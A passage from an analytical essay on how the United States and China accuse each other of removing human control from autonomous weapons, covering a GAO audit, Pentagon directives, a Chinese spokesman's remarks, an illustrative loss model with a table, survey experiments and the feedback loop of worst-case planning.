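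On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published an audit of another set of Pentagon guidelines, the six "responsible AI" tenets adopted in 2021. The GAO questioned officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had staff in only three of its ten authorised posts.

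Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, some were at an early stage, and the tenets are a memo rather than a binding instruction. Still, the audit weakens the case for inferring careful practice from published rules, as the commission did when it compared the United States with its rivals.

Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. The Pentagon had not published an update by early December. CSIS notes that the memorandum also puts the directive on a fixed annual revision cycle for the first time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for only modest changes to the definitions.

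The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The imaginary loitering munition with its radio off would struggle to meet that standard, because nobody can monitor or correct it. American policy will become stricter if the revised directive applies this definition to weapons after launch, but little will change if the Pentagon applies it only to testing and maintenance.

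In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with its own rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The provisions stress human judgment and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of both technologies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, though it would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

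The Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work towards an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day the Army told its staff to speed up the fielding of several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", by fiscal year 2028. On 2 December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported another memo setting deadlines for the command. None of these plans specifies who will choose the targets.

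American allies use wording about as flexible. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional study, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states jointly advocated "meaningful human control" in Geneva, but Australia was not among them. These documents describe the allies' own duties and are not evidence about what China or Russia does.

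The United States fits the first two of the five meanings in the opening section, because it writes about machines that choose targets and refuses to be bound. It also fits the other three, because Phalanx crews can let software choose which incoming missile to shoot, although the target is normally a machine. A Chinese analyst who used the loose standard in Trump's memorandum could accuse Washington of everything the memorandum alleges about America's competitors.

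An analyst in Beijing can read the Pentagon's directive, the GAO's complaints about it and a senator's letter, but an American analyst has no comparable documents from the PLA. American officials therefore have more excuse to assume the worst about China than Chinese officials have to assume the worst about the United States.

### Beijing's accusation

China's defence ministry made a similar accusation in March 2026, when its spokesman, Jiang Bin, was asked about reports that the Pentagon had requested unrestricted access to American technology firms' AI. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, he said "allowing algorithms to determine life and death" could erode accountability in war. He warned of a future like the one in the film *The Terminator*, insisted on "human primacy" and offered to work on rules through the UN.

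Jiang's evidence was a request to software companies. It shows that the Pentagon did not want a supplier to limit what it could do, but not that an algorithm had decided whom to kill. The report of his remarks doesn't mention the declared US limits in Directive 3000.09, and Trump's memorandum doesn't mention the Lima sentence or the PLA newspaper articles that defend the human commander.

His statement is based a little on observation, since the request had really happened. It is also worst-case planning, because he went straight from access to the most frightening way to use it. Mirror imaging is harder to detect. The Chinese diplomats told researchers that they expected advanced countries to build weapons with no human oversight. They may have been reasoning from what they thought AI would make possible for any army, including their own.

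Jiang also had a political purpose. He linked AI to American dominance and the violation of other countries' sovereignty, which are Beijing's usual complaints. He could make the accusation without risk because, although PLA units are also asking companies for software that finds targets and advises commanders, no Chinese auditor will publish a report on how they use it.

Three months later, Bloomberg's report on the American targeting manual gave Beijing better evidence than Jiang had had. The manual envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put a human on the loop rather than out of it. But the idea is in American doctrine, and although the Pentagon did not publish the manual, Chinese officials can quote the passage from Bloomberg's report.

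### When planning for the worst makes sense

There is a good case for worst-case planning. Armies take years to design, buy and learn to use weapons, but a government can change its intentions quickly. Work made the point in passing when he described a defence programme built around what potential adversaries can do, "not necessarily intentions". Software strengthens the case, because one update could switch a Chinese drone fleet from operator approval to automatic attack without any visible preparation. Trusting a signed treaty can also go badly wrong, as it did with the Soviet germ weapons programme.

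This argument supports preparing for a rival that has dropped human control. Whether it also supports dropping control oneself depends on the alternatives, as a small example can show. The example uses invented numbers to measure losses in arbitrary units, with 100 for a disaster that one's own weapon causes, such as an attack on a friendly city that widens the war.

- Keeping limits on one's own weapons costs nothing if the rival has kept control too. If the rival has dropped it, and gains the speed that supporters of the claim expect, the loss is 40.
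- Keeping limits while building defences, such as jammers, decoys and interceptors, costs 5 in any case. Good defences cut the loss from 40 to 15. Weak ones cut it only to 25.
- Dropping limits cuts the loss from 40 to 10, but brings a 15 percent chance of the disaster, which adds an average loss of 15 whatever the rival does.

If *p* is the probability that the rival has dropped control, the average loss is 40*p* for keeping limits, 5 + 15*p* with good defences, 5 + 25*p* with weak defences, and 15 + 10*p* for dropping limits.

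| Probability that the rival has dropped control | Keep limits | Keep limits, good defences | Keep limits, weak defences | Drop limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 90% | 36 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 24 |

If good defences are available, keeping limits without adding defences is best when the probability that the rival has dropped its own limits is below 20 percent. Above that, it is best to keep limits and add defences, and dropping limits is never best, even if the rival has certainly done so. If defences are weak, dropping limits is best once the probability passes two-thirds. So a reader could accept that the rival has probably dropped control and still reject doing the same, depending on how well jamming and interception work.

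A strict worst-case planner ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. If this planner considers only what the rival might do, and treats accidents as an average loss, the worst results are 40 for keeping limits, 20 with good defences, 30 with weak ones and 25 for dropping limits. The planner would then choose good defences if they exist and drop limits if they don't. With only weak defences available, the planner would drop limits even if there were just a 1 percent chance that the rival had done so. At that probability, the average loss would be 15.1 from dropping limits and 0.4 from simply keeping them.

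But that planner is pessimistic about the rival's weapons but not about their own. If the disaster happens, dropping limits leads to a loss of 110, by far the worst result in the example. A planner who applied the rule consistently would keep limits and build whatever defences were available. Gallego warned that adversaries might provoke such accidents in hastily fielded American systems to turn allies against hosting US forces. If they can, a disaster becomes more likely just when a rival has most to gain from it.

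The example's result can also shift in the other direction. If better software cut the chance of disaster from 15 to 5 percent, dropping limits would be better than keeping them and doing nothing else once the probability passed one in six, and it would be better even than good defences. The weapon's reliability can therefore matter more than anything known about the rival, and reliability is what Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about.

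A country can also prepare for a rival dropping human control without removing its own people from every decision. Its navy can let software shoot down missiles at sea and still require a person to approve attacks on land, where the chance of killing civilians is much higher. The country can also build and test an autonomous mode without allowing its crews to use it, so that it can respond faster if the rival does drop human control.

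### What the claim does to public opinion

Statements about rivals also affect how much autonomy voters will accept. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published two survey experiments on American attitudes to autonomous weapons. Earlier polls had found broad opposition, but they asked about the weapons in isolation. Horowitz found that people were significantly more willing to see the United States develop autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups were doing so. People were also much more willing to see the weapons used when that would protect American troops.

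Someone might support the Pentagon building such a weapon as a deterrent and still want a person to approve each attack. The experiments also measure reactions to a statement about foreigners that respondents had no means of checking, so a false claim about China could raise support as much as a true one.

In a later experiment with Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes toward autonomous weapons depended heavily on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. A politician who wants public backing can therefore talk about either the enemy or the weapon's accuracy, and the enemy is the easier subject because tests can disprove claims about accuracy.

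All three experiments tested Americans, so they can't show whether Chinese respondents would react the same way to news of an American programme, and assuming they would is mirror imaging. Public opinion also has less direct influence on military policy in Beijing and Moscow, where the reactions of a few leaders matter more.

Horowitz later worked at the Pentagon, where his job included updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022, according to NOTUS. The updated version kept the requirement for human judgment, although American officials had by then been warning about Chinese and Russian autonomous weapons for seven years. So fear of rivals can raise support for such weapons without determining policy.

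### How each side's claim can make the other's true

Suppose neither China nor the United States intends to let drones choose their own targets, but each thinks the other probably does. Washington sets up a command for autonomous warfare. Chinese officers can see the command and its budget but not the rules for its weapons, so they assume the worst and ask their engineers for a mode that works without an operator. American intelligence finds out about the mode. Officials in Washington then say they were right all along and loosen their own rules, which confirms what the Chinese officers feared. Both beliefs were false at first but became true because the two sides acted on them.

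The American targeting manual cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason to consider full autonomy, and the PLA Daily commentary on the Iran war cites the American use of AI as a reason for the PLA to move faster. Neither document shows that the other country has removed a person from a decision.

Secrecy makes this worse, and some of it is deliberate. In 2015 Work said that the Pentagon would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and that he wanted competitors to wonder what was behind the curtain. A Chinese planner who plans for the worst, as American planners do, will assume that the Pentagon is hiding weapons without human control. Work himself described a similar episode, in which the Soviets, after an American demonstration of precision weapons in 1977, held a large exercise based on what they thought the Americans had achieved.

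In the invented example, suppose defences are weak and there is a 70 percent chance that the rival has dropped control. Dropping limits then gives an average loss of 22, slightly better than the 22.5 from keeping them and building defences. But if dropping limits pushes the rival to follow, and the probability rises to 90 percent, the average loss from dropping them becomes 24, and keeping them is the better choice.

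The commission applied this logic to nuclear weapons. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something harmful because it fears that the other will, and argued that countries have less reason to build risky nuclear launch systems while they are confident that others are not building them. It did not extend the argument to conventional weapons, where it expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty. One could defend the difference by saying that every leader wants to keep personal control of nuclear weapons, while an army might gain by cheating on drones. But that defence again relies on step 2 of the claim, that removing the human brings an advantage.

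It is unclear how much the feedback has driven events so far. Russia and Ukraine developed similar drones mainly because both faced jamming, and they would probably have done so whatever each believed about the other's doctrine. The United States has its own reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, including what it has learned from Ukraine, and Congress would probably fund many of them even without a Chinese programme. In the documents, officials on both sides cite the rival as a reason, but officials often do this to justify something they already want.

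Either government could slow the cycle without a treaty by publishing its rule for what drones do when they lose contact with their operators. A rival could not verify the rule by inspecting one drone, but in a war it could check it against manuals, wreckage and what captured crews said. The Pentagon's overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place to start, and would give Beijing something more specific to answer than a charge that algorithms are deciding life and death.
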